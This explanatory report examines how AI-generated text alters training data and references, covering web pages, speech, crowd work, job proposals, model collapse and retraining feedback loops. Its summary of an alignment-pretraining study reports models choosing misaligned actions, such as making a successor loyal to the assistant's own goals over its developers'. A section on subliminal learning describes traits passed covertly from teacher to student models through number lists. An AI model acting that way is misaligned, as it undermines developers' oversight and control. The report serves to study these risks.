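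The spread of AI text matters mainly because it differs from what people write. Dolezal and colleagues measured how closely pairs of pages matched in meaning and found that AI pages resembled one another 33% more than other pages did. AI pages were also more cheerful, with an average positive-sentiment score of 0.70 compared with 0.34. Months with more AI text had more similar pages (a correlation of 0.47) and more positive ones (0.56). Those correlations are weak evidence by themselves, since any two things that both climb for three years will correlate. The direct comparison between pages is better evidence, though it may partly reflect who uses AI. For example, if shops use AI more than other sites do, AI pages would tend to be more cheerful partly because shops were already describing their products that way long before 2022.

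The same study found no significant fall in factual accuracy, which 50 paid fact-checkers assessed, or in variety of style. Most Americans in its survey expected both to fall, and 83% leaned toward the view that individual styles are disappearing. But with 33 monthly data points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be significant by the usual test. The correlation for sameness of style was 0.24, in the direction people fear, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The correlation for factual errors was −0.19, which if anything suggests slightly fewer errors.

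A model trained on these pages would learn a more positive and less varied norm for writing than one trained on people's own work, even before considering the effects of repeated rounds of such training.

### Picking up words from a chatbot

Writers can paste in a chatbot's words without adopting them, so unscripted speech is a stricter test of whether people themselves have changed. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024; latest version April 2026), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues analysed 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged spontaneous. They estimated how common each word that ChatGPT overuses would have been without ChatGPT, using a blend of other words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and that had followed the same trend before November 2022.

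In science and technology podcasts, the share of episodes containing "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after the release. The rise was around 30% in business and education podcasts and 9% in a sample across all topics, but the share fell slightly in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words that early GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

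The press and social media then made "delve" a mark of machine writing, and newer GPT models stopped favouring it. By the last six months of the data, its use had dropped to 15% below the estimate in science and technology podcasts and 35% below across all topics, while use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated. Avoiding a word because chatbots use it is also an effect of chatbots, so speech has not simply returned to its 2021 state.

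The researchers also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot had secret instructions to use one of two synonyms, for example "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 people had spotted the pattern.

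The evidence from Yakura and colleagues covers single words, English-speaking podcasters and one session of a game, which is too narrow to support their conclusion that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for training data. Someone who says "mug" instead of "cup" still wants the same things and would object to the same things. The experiment does show that a chatbot can change what people do without their noticing, but it does not show whether the same happens with opinions.

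### Paying people for human answers

Developers who don't trust the web can hire people to supply answers, usually through sites where workers do small online tasks for small fees. These answers go directly into references. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology. Of these, 100 had collected written answers this way, and within that group 58 had used the workers to evaluate models' output and 38 to train models.

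Some crowd workers appear to use language models to do their tasks. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an early study, estimated that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk had used one for 33–46% of the summaries they submitted. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), asked 168 workers on Prolific, a site that caters to researchers, to summarise scientific abstracts. About a third of those summaries appeared to come from a model.

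Two years later, in July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy for *A Penny for Your Prompts* and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text and unusual keystrokes. They suspected under 10% of respondents on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk of using a model. These figures shouldn't be read as a trend, because summarising an abstract is more of a chore than giving an opinion about drones, and so invites more shortcuts. The groups were also small, at around 50 people each, and the researchers couldn't confirm who had used a model or whether it had only tidied up the grammar.

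When researchers asked another 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that anyone had, but too few people had been suspected of using AI without the request for this to be strong evidence that it worked. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced AI use but made the answers worse. These figures predate the wide availability of AI agents that can fill in a web form by themselves, so they may already be out of date.

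Many researchers have seen model-written answers in their own data. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 of the 100 respondents with experience had seen them, as had 60% of those with more than five years' experience. Six of the 44 had left the answers in without treating them differently. Nine of the survey's 155 respondents admitted using AI to fill it in. The payments firm would have the same problem if it hired temps to show its assistant how a careful person handles invoices, and some of them secretly asked the assistant what to do.

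### A cover letter that used to mean something

In these cases AI changed who produced the data. It can also reduce what people can learn from a familiar signal, and economists have documented one example in detail on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short remote jobs. Each applicant there names a price and writes a brief proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) covers about 61,000 coding jobs worth $30 to $250 and their 2.7 million applications, from January 2021 to July 2024.

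They had a language model grade proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for signs that the applicant had read the job post and understood the task. A near-copy of another proposal by the same worker got no credit for those signs. They also used the site's click records to measure how long each applicant took between opening the job post and applying, which employers never see. Before ChatGPT, the average was about a minute and a half.

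That minute and a half was informative. In the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory, an action can signal ability if it is easier for able people than for others. Workers who spent longer on a proposal got higher grades for it and, once hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers couldn't see the effort, but they could see the proposal, and one that was a standard deviation better helped an applicant as much as cutting the price by $25.67.

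In April 2023 the site added a button that writes a proposal from the job post and the worker's profile. Proposals written with it scored an average of 11.9 out of 18, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT, and the ones workers spent longer on scored slightly lower. By mid-2024, a better proposal was worth only $14.85. Before ChatGPT, each extra point was associated with a 1.7-percentage-point higher chance that the job would end with a five-star rating. Afterwards, Galdin and Silbert found no link. The time a worker spent on a proposal still predicted good work almost as well as before, but the proposal no longer showed how much time that was.

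The finding about ratings is based on 1,659 jobs from the later period and covers only workers whom employers chose, which tends to make any relationship look weaker than it is. Still, the standard error is small enough to rule out a link as strong as the old one. Employers in 2024 also seem to have kept paying for a quality that had stopped predicting results, unless they valued something the ratings don't measure.

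Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect of losing the signal completely by building a model of the pre-ChatGPT market and removing the proposals from it. In this simulation, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often, and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%, but the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because nobody had to spend time writing proposals.

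Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, tracked 5.8 million applications on the same site from before to after the button's launch. The correlation between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, starting in the first month. It fell even for letters written without the button, because employers couldn't tell which letters had been written with it. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%, which probably favours established workers over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages in the five months after the launch, though they call that result preliminary.

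The employers adjusted within weeks, and the experienced ones adjusted most. An AI hiring assistant whose base policy came from employers' choices in 2021 would still value a tailored proposal at about $25, and the KL penalty would keep it close to that policy. A detector of unusual inputs might have flagged the sudden improvement in proposals, but an engineer could easily have seen it as a good sign.

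### The economy so far

In the economy as a whole, the changes are much harder to see. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that building data centres had raised GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its old trend, but Furman assumed that three quarters of it went on imports, which don't add to GDP. The estimate leaves out any productivity gains, and Furman calls the signs of these "debatable and not large". Furman also stresses that the estimate comes from a single model.

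In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judged that AI's effects on productivity had so far been small, and its effects on jobs small and somewhat mixed. They noted that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

A total can stay steady while its parts change a lot. Excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres, US private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and spending on factory construction fell by 22% in a year. AI is only one possible cause. Even so, a model of a building supplier's normal orders could go badly out of date in a year when GDP growth looked ordinary.

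Jobs show the same contrast. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

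About half of the 19% comes from job growth in other occupations. According to the researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), young people's employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations after November 2022 and grew by about 10% in the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and their payroll data show a larger gap than national surveys do.

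*Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at about 75,000 hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. Fewer people were also leaving their jobs, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not clearly differ from that at other firms.

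In both countries, the change shows up mostly in hiring. New hires are a small share of total employment, much as new pages are a small share of the web, so a reference built on recent hiring would go stale years before one built on headcount looked out of date.

### Which references have moved most

These measurements use different scales and cover different dates, so any ranking is rough. Tailored job proposals, written answers on the worst-affected crowd-work site and new commercial web pages have changed the most. They used to be decent evidence that a person had spent time on them, because writing was hard work, but AI now lets people produce them with almost no effort. Hiring of young people in exposed occupations has changed too, though it is unsettled how much of that is due to AI. The vocabulary of speech has shifted a little, in both directions. GDP and total employment have changed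 little, and any change on government and university websites is too small for the detectors to establish.

Written text is a less steady reference, but it is the data developers can collect most cheaply and in the largest amounts. The steadier references are mostly totals such as GDP, and knowing that GDP is close to its usual path doesn't help an assistant decide whether to pay an invoice.

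## What happens when models are trained on the output of earlier models?

The payments firm will eventually have to replace its assistant, and the obvious training data for the successor is the firm's files. By then, most of the recent decisions in those files will be the first assistant's. If the firm does this every year, each new assistant is trained mostly on the previous one's decisions, and only the first was trained on the clerks' decisions. Developers of language models are in a similar position, because they train each new model on web text partly generated by earlier models. Synthetic training data is data produced by a model rather than by people or direct measurement. Model collapse is the loss of quality or diversity when successive models are trained on earlier models' output.

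### How rare cases disappear

Suppose the clerks' files hold 1,000 decisions about invoices with new bank details. The clerks phoned the supplier 900 times, held the invoice 89 times and paid without checking 10 times. In the remaining case, a clerk thought a letter looked suspicious and drove to the supplier's office to ask.

The first assistant learns these frequencies perfectly. It then handles 1,000 such invoices, picking each action at random with the learned probabilities, and the second assistant learns only from those 1,000 decisions. The chance that none of them is a visit is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the second assistant gives visits a probability of zero, and so will every later assistant, because no visits will appear in its training data. If the decisions do include visits, there may by chance be two or three instead of the expected one, and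 the second assistant will learn that higher frequency.

| Action | Share of the clerks' decisions | Chance it has vanished after 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the supplier | 0.1% | 37% | 53% | 73% | 84% |
| Pay without checking | 1% | under 0.01% | 0.2% | 4% | 18% |

This process is neutral between care and carelessness. Across many such firms, the average share of visits would stay at one in 1,000 in every round, though most firms would lose them entirely and a few would end up with far too many. But rarer actions tend to vanish first, regardless of their value, and in a well-run office the most elaborate precautions are often among the rarest actions. Quantilizers and KL penalties both rule out actions that have zero probability under the base policy, so once visits have vanished from it, the successor could not take them up again even if its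 score rewarded them.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each model copies the frequencies exactly and learns only from its predecessor's samples, one action eventually replaces all the others. Each action's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. The payments office would most likely end up phoning every time, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that it would end up paying every such invoice unchecked.

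Real models add their own errors to this bad luck. A model may be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two humps, or the training procedure may be biased toward some solutions over others. These errors can give probability to things that never happened. A reference drawn from several generations of models can therefore include things nobody did, as well as missing rare things people did.

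### The 2024 experiments

Shumailov and colleagues looked for both effects in OPT-125m, a language model from Meta that was small even then, with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on Wikipedia text. Then they cut that text into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and trained the next generation of the model on the results.

They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model chooses between, so lower is better. Before any of this training, the model scored 115 on the Wikipedia text. When no original text was kept after the first generation, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 in later generations. When each round included a random 10% of the original text, it rose only slightly.

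The decay was more visible in the models' writing than in these averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model produced a list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also more text that it would never have produced.

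The experiment's design was harsh, which affects how to interpret the results. In the first version, each generation learned only from the one before. The models also generated text by beam search, which looks for a highly probable continuation and so discards unusual wording before it can be lost by chance. Even so, 28 is still far better than 115, so even the later generations kept most of what they learned about the task.

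### Replacing old data or adding to it

Existing web data remains available after a developer trains a model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the previous training set with each model's output and adding that output to all the earlier data.

Researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written these stories, so even the "real" data were synthetic. When stories generated by the trained models replaced the earlier ones, each generation of models predicted the original stories less well. When the new stories were added to the earlier ones instead, later generations did as well as the first or better. The size of the training set alone did not explain the difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers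 replaced the old stories with as many new ones as the accumulated set contained.

A simplified case shows why accumulation helps so much. Suppose each model fits a straight line to data, then generates new data from that line plus random noise. If new data replace old, every round adds the same amount of squared error, so the total grows as 1 + 1 + 1 and so on, without limit. If data accumulate, the batch added in round n is 1/n of the pool, so its noise moves the line 1/n as much and adds 1/n² as much squared error. The total is then 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds about 1.64. With a purely synthetic set that grows each round, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which grows without limit, but very slowly. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025) proves that, for simple models of this kind, collapse is almost certain unless the data grow fast enough or developers retain them.

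The reassurance applies mainly to average error. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the comparison with models that generate faces, replacing the data produced models that could draw only one face. Accumulating the data kept the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but error still rose slowly, and the faces no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Like the clerk's visit, glasses are a detail whose loss barely changes an average, so an engineer who tracked only the average would probably miss it.

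### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that much of the alarm about model collapse comes from loose use of the term. (Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation study.) They read 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any rise in error, error that grows forever, loss of variety, loss of rare cases and the appearance of invented cases. Two groups disagreed about whether the same graph showed collapse. It showed an image generator's error doubling by the fifth round and then levelling off. One group counted any rise in error as collapse, while the other said there was no collapse because the error had stopped rising.

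Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the worst results come from unrealistic conditions, especially discarding all earlier data. Companies training the largest models have been using more data each time, filtering it better and keeping the old human text. With these practices, the researchers expect no catastrophic rise in error.

Their argument about timescales needs more care. In the model where each generation copies frequencies exactly, the expected number of rounds before one outcome takes over is proportional to the number of data points times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the starting distribution. For the firm's 1,000 decisions, that is hundreds of rounds. For the roughly one quadrillion tokens of public text, it is trillions of models, so they conclude that total collapse poses virtually no present threat.

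But total collapse is only the last stage. In the same model, an item that appears exactly once has a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round, whether the record holds 1,000 items or a quadrillion. A bigger record includes more kinds of rare event, but those it includes only once are no safer. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that models will lose some real rare cases and say that nobody yet knows how many or how fast. The more important gap for a safety reference is that, they say, nobody has connected the various ways of handling old data to any definition of collapse other than average error.

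The kind of synthetic text matters too. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models at Meta, with up to 3 billion parameters, on web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. The synthetic text was either web pages rewritten by a model or textbook chapters composed by a model from keywords or outlines. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary pages reached a given level of error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on the synthetic textbooks gave notably higher error, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. This is probably because a rewritten page still contains what its human author knew, while a composed chapter contains only what the model had retained.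 The experiment covered a single round of training, so it can't show whether rewriting the same page ten times would be as harmless.

### Learning from models that learn from one another

Most of this work studies a single model trained on its own output, but a firm's assistant might also learn from the output of other firms' assistants. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent such arrangements as a diagram with an arrow from each source of data to each model that learns from it. They define collapse as a model's error growing without limit relative to the error it would have had if trained on the same amount of real data.

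They prove that the shape of the map determines which models collapse. If three vendors' payment bots train only on one another, all three collapse, because no arrow leads to them from a stable source. Suppose a fourth bot learns mostly from human clerks but takes a fixed share of its data, say 5%, from one of the three. It collapses too, because the human data can't cancel errors that keep growing in the other source. But a model that learns entirely from synthetic data is safe if every chain of sources behind it starts from a stable one.

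These results describe what happens after unlimited rounds, so the 5% bot might still do well for years. The proofs cover linear regression and a broader class of statistical estimators, and they assume that every model is learning the same unchanging thing. The results suggest that the overall percentage of AI text in a training set isn't enough to judge the risk, because text from a model that keeps learning from people carries less risk than a smaller amount from bots that learn only from each other. Wu and colleagues also count a frozen model as a stable source because its errors don't grow, but a frozen model can still be out of date.

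### Small languages first

A quadrillion tokens of text is mostly text in a few large languages. In *Position*, another position paper, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue that it is no reassurance for languages with little human writing online. Text in these languages is already among the rare cases that models lose first. The share of synthetic text may also rise faster in these languages. Generating text is cheap, so the volume of synthetic text may follow the number of speakers, while the volume of human text online depends more on a community's money and access. A small community may even have to publish AI text in its own language to keep its share of all text from shrinking further, even though doing so pollutes its own data.

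Jarvis and colleagues have only thin evidence so far, from a test they call preliminary. They measured how well GPT-2, a 2019 model, predicted sentences in several languages, then added generated sentences and measured again. The languages that GPT-2 had predicted less well shifted most, and all the languages began to look more alike. But the worst affected were Swedish and Polish, neither of which is obscure, and the paper gives the number of added sentences as 5,000 in one place and 2,000 in another.

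Filtering out AI text could make things worse for the same communities, because software that looks for unnatural language may also remove unusual human language. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a widely used collection of web text whose makers discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad words". This removed abuse, but also pages by people who had reclaimed those words. A payments firm could make the same mistake if it deleted odd-looking decisions, such as the clerk's drive to the supplier, from its files as probable machine errors.

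### How quickly human data corrects a model

The results so far concern errors that accumulate. A regular supply of human text can also remove errors that a model already has, and Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out how fast. Suppose that in each round a share λ of the training data comes from the current model and the rest from people whose behaviour doesn't change. With unlimited data and perfect training, the next model reproduces the mixture:

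next model = (1 − λ) × people + λ × current model

Subtracting "people" from both sides shows that the gap between the next model and people is λ times the present gap. After t rounds, the gap is λ to the power t times the original gap. If people phone to check 90% of invoices with new bank details and the first assistant phones to check only 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points. With λ at 0.35, it falls to 10.5 points after one round, 3.7 after two and 1.3 after three, which is about 4% of the original gap. With λ at 0.9, about 35% of the gap remains after ten rounds.

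That calculation assumes each round uses a fresh mixture. If developers keep all earlier data, the first model's mistakes stay in the pool, and new human data can only dilute them. Hardt proves that the gap then shrinks polynomially, in proportion to t raised to the power −s, where s is the human share of each round's additions. The last column below shows the gap for a starting pool as large as one round's additions.

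| Synthetic share of new data | Rounds | Gap left with a fresh mixture each round | Gap left if all data are kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 3 | 4% | 44% |
| 90% | 10 | 35% | 81% |

When only 10% of the data added each round are human, halving the remaining gap eventually takes about 1,000 times as many rounds as have already passed. The gap still closes in principle, but an economy that changes every year would not stay the same for 1,000 rounds of training. If each round uses a fresh mixture, the gap can close even as the human share declines toward zero, provided that the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit. If all data are kept, the condition is stricter, because each round's new human data must be counted as a share of the whole pool, and the sum of those smaller shares must grow without limit.

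Keeping old data protects against losing rare cases, as the children's stories showed, but it also preserves any errors in the early data. If the firm's first assistant copied the clerks well, the firm should keep all the old data for training later assistants. It would do better to keep only the clerks' decisions if the first assistant copied them badly. To do that, it must have recorded who made each decision, which is easy in a payments office but much harder on the web.

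The first row's figure of 35% is close to the estimated AI share of newly published web text, but its encouraging result may not apply to real training, because developers don't train on a simple sample of new pages. Hardt's model also assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the chance losses described earlier. With λ at 1, it predicts no change, whereas a real model trained only on its own samples would gradually lose its rare cases.

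A more serious problem for a safety reference is the model's assumption that the human source is fixed and correct. Evidence that crowd workers submit chatbot answers, and that people pick up a chatbot's vocabulary, casts doubt on whether the source is fixed. A changing source needs its own treatment. Cloned voices undermine the assumption that the source is correct, at least if "correct" means safe to imitate. The theorem is only about agreement with the human source, so it would hold even if the clerks were wrong about everything.

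The mixture also has to contain people's responses to each kind of situation. Hardt's result for a fresh mixture holds separately for every context, so the relevant λ is the synthetic share in that context. Suppose clerks still decide 65% of the firm's invoices, but software alone has always handled the thousand tiny hourly bills. For those bills λ is 1, and clerks' decisions on ordinary invoices, however many there are, won't correct the assistant's mistakes unless the assistant happens to generalise correctly from them. If AI systems handle new kinds of business from the first day, there will be no human record of the cases where a reference has the least evidence to draw on.

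### What a base model expects of an AI

Developers usually build an assistant from a base model, a language model that has learned to predict a huge body of text in a first stage of training called pretraining. The appeal of staying close to a base model depends largely on treating it as a model of people. But pretraining text also describes AI systems, in news reports, research papers and films, and a model told that it is an AI assistant may draw on those descriptions instead.

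Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, from scratch. They trained the first on ordinary text. For the second, they replaced about 9% of the documents to remove most discussion of AI. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other.

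They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 situations, each with two possible actions. In one, the assistant must design its own successor and can make the new system loyal either to its developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The first group of questions drew on articles, blog posts and podcasts, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. The second group drew on textbooks and had no matching documents.

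| Training text | Misaligned choices, matched questions | Misaligned choices, unmatched questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random between two options would score 50%. On the matched questions, the model trained on ordinary text therefore did little better than chance, and the one trained on stories of bad behaviour did no worse than chance, so these scores are weak evidence of bad intentions. The drop to 22% on unmatched questions when discussion of AI was removed is better evidence that ordinary text about AI had made the good answer less likely. The fall to 6% is stronger evidence still, because it shows that the good stories taught the model more than the answers to particular questions.

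The effects partly survived further training. After standard training to be a helpful and safe assistant, and with a prompt asking for helpful and safe behaviour, the model trained on stories of good behaviour chose the misaligned action on 9% of matched questions, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. However, the model trained on text about bad behaviour now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

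The experiment used models far smaller than current ones, and the researchers had the resources to train only one of each kind. The further training left out several methods that leading companies now use. The test also only asked models to choose between two written options, and a model that chose the good option could still behave badly when given tools and a long task.

The size of the 1% effect is striking for a developer who wants a human reference, because under Hardt's arithmetic a synthetic share of 1% would hardly matter. But the relevant λ was again the local synthetic share, not the 1% share of all text. The researchers had written about 2,800 documents for each matched question, and ordinary text contains very little about what an AI should do when it designs its successor, so the synthetic documents probably dominated the text on that topic.

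How a base model represents people depends on the text a developer gives it to continue. If the payments firm gives it the opening of a clerk's log, it will mostly draw on records of office work. If the firm begins with "You are an AI payments assistant", it may draw on text about AI, including accounts of earlier assistants that went wrong. As AI systems do more in the world, that body of text will grow, and the way current assistants behave will influence how future base models predict an assistant will act. Adding stories about assistants behaving well may be a sensible way to improve those predictions. But the resulting base policy reflects what its developers wanted, as written up by other models, and no longer has the authority of a record of what people did.

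### Traits passed on through numbers

Anyone who reads the training data can see the stories about AI in it, but Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can also pass on a trait through data that appear unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe and repeat the procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that isn't made up solely of numbers in the right format, and train a "student" model on the rest. The student never sees the instruction, but it becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

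*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when they used computer code or written reasoning instead of numbers, but not when teacher and student came from different original models. Xie and Hu distinguish the effect from model collapse because it can happen in a single round and need not make the student less capable.

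Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It depended on LoRA, a common way to save money by training a small add-on while leaving the original model unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and vanished when the researchers retrained the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One model named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before the researchers trained it on numbers generated by a teacher model that loved wolves. After training with its default opening instructions, it named wolves in up to 50.4% of answers when tested with the same instructions, but in at most 19.9% when tested with instructions that called it ChatGPT. When both training and testing used the ChatGPT instructions, the figure reached 97.9%.

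They tested only models that anyone can download, and the effect appeared in two families but not in a third. Cloud and colleagues had found it most reliably in OpenAI's models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it trains those models, so nobody outside the company can say whether the same explanation applies to them.

This makes subliminal learning a minor worry for base models, at least on present evidence, because pretraining adjusts the whole model and mixes text from many people and many unrelated models. It is more of a concern for the payments firm's yearly replacement. The firm would probably start from the same original model each time, train a cheap add-on and use the same opening instructions, which are the conditions under which traits passed most easily. If the first assistant tended to pay too quickly, the firm could delete every rushed payment from the files and the successor might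 still pick up the habit from the rest. But the published tests mostly involve favourite animals, and it is unknown whether a habit like that would pass in the same way.

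## Does retraining on fresh data keep a reference current?

The usual remedy for an out-of-date model is to retrain it on recent data. The payments firm could refresh its reference every January from the previous year's files. But suppliers and thieves respond to the assistant, so those files partly record the effects of last year's assistant.

### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) is the standard analysis of this loop and founded the field of that name. It introduced a map from each deployed model to the data that results from deploying it. A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data that the first model's deployment produces. It is optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data from its own deployment.

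Their example is a biased coin, but suppliers can illustrate the same point. Suppose half the firm's suppliers are established and deliver on time 70% of the time, and the other half are new and deliver on time 30% of the time. The assistant forecasts each supplier's chance of delivering on time. The firm pays suppliers with high forecasts sooner, which helps them buy materials and deliver. Suppose each percentage point of forecast above 50% raises the true rate by 0.2 points, and each point below 50% lowers it by the same amount.

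The first model learns the old rates and forecasts that 70% of deliveries from established suppliers will arrive on time. Once the firm acts on that forecast, 74% of those suppliers' deliveries arrive on time. A model retrained on the new data forecasts 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%. With further retraining, the forecast and the rate soon settle at 75%.

| | Established: forecast | Established: actual | New: forecast | New: actual | Average squared error |
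|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 70% | 74% | 30% | 26% | 0.194 |
| Stable model | 75% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0.188 |
| Optimal model | 83% | 77% | 17% | 23% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's forecasts are exaggerated and less accurate as descriptions of each group. The model still has the lowest error because extreme forecasts push suppliers toward extreme results, which are easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, which means fitting the data as they are.

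Ordinary retraining is a search for the stable model. As Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a developer can check whether a model is stable using only data collected while it is deployed. To check whether it is optimal, the developer would also need to know what data every other model would have produced.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers. A manager who checked the settled assistant would find that it forecasts a 25% chance of on-time delivery for new suppliers, and that 25% of their deliveries arrive on time. The year's files would not show that the on-time rate was 30% before the firm began paying these suppliers late.

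### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / L

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far they can move when the model changes by a given amount. The distance between two sets of data is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if each were a pile of earth. L measures how much a shift in the data can change the gradient of the error, which determines how training adjusts the model. (The paper writes β for this, but Hardt uses β for something else.) γ measures how sharply the error curves upward as the model moves away from its best setting. When γ is large, a given change in the gradient moves the best setting only slightly.

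Retraining any two models, each on the data it produces, leaves them at most ε × L / γ times as far apart as before. If that factor is one half, ten rounds of retraining bring a model about a thousand times closer to the stable one. The stable model is also close to the optimal one if ε is small and small changes in the data have a limited effect on the error.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle if any of the theorem's conditions is dropped. Suppose the firm phones suppliers only when the assistant's estimate of fraud is above some threshold. While the firm is phoning, thieves go elsewhere, so the next model's estimate is low and the calls stop. The thieves then come back, the following model's estimate is high, and the cycle repeats forever. This happens because a tiny change in the estimate across the threshold completely changes what the thieves do.

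Such thresholds are common. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of Wisconsin public schools, where pupils' chances of graduating jump at the cutoff below which schools step in to help. Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by having the developer choose at random among the models from successive rounds. This mixture is stable, however people respond to it, if the training method's average error approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. The result also holds when many firms' models affect one another's data.

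That makes stability much easier to reach, but no more valuable. Farina and Perdomo cite earlier examples in which a stable solution has the highest error of any available model when each is judged on the data it produces.

### A weak signal can win

The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues requires the model's influence to be small. Hardt asks what happens when it is large. In Hardt's model, the average outcome for a given case is

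α × stable signal + β × the deployed model's prediction

The stable signal is the part of an outcome that does not depend on which model is deployed. Suppose the assistant rates suppliers from 0 to 100, and the first assistant gives a well-run supplier with a stable signal of 80 a rating of only 30. If the weight on the stable signal (α) is 0.1 and the weight on the rating (β) is 0.9, the supplier's measured performance depends mostly on how the firm treats it. Its first-year performance is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 30 = 35, which becomes the next assistant's rating.

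| Rounds of retraining | Rating | Share of the initial error left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 100% |
| 1 | 35 | 90% |
| 5 | 50.5 | 59% |
| 10 | 62.6 | 35% |
| 20 | 73.9 | 12% |
| 44 | 79.5 | 1% |

Each round multiplies the error by β, so any β between 0 and 1 eventually removes it. The ratings settle at α / (1 − β) times the signal, which here equals the signal itself. With β at 1.1, the distance from the resting point grows by 10% a round and is nearly seven times as large after 20 rounds.

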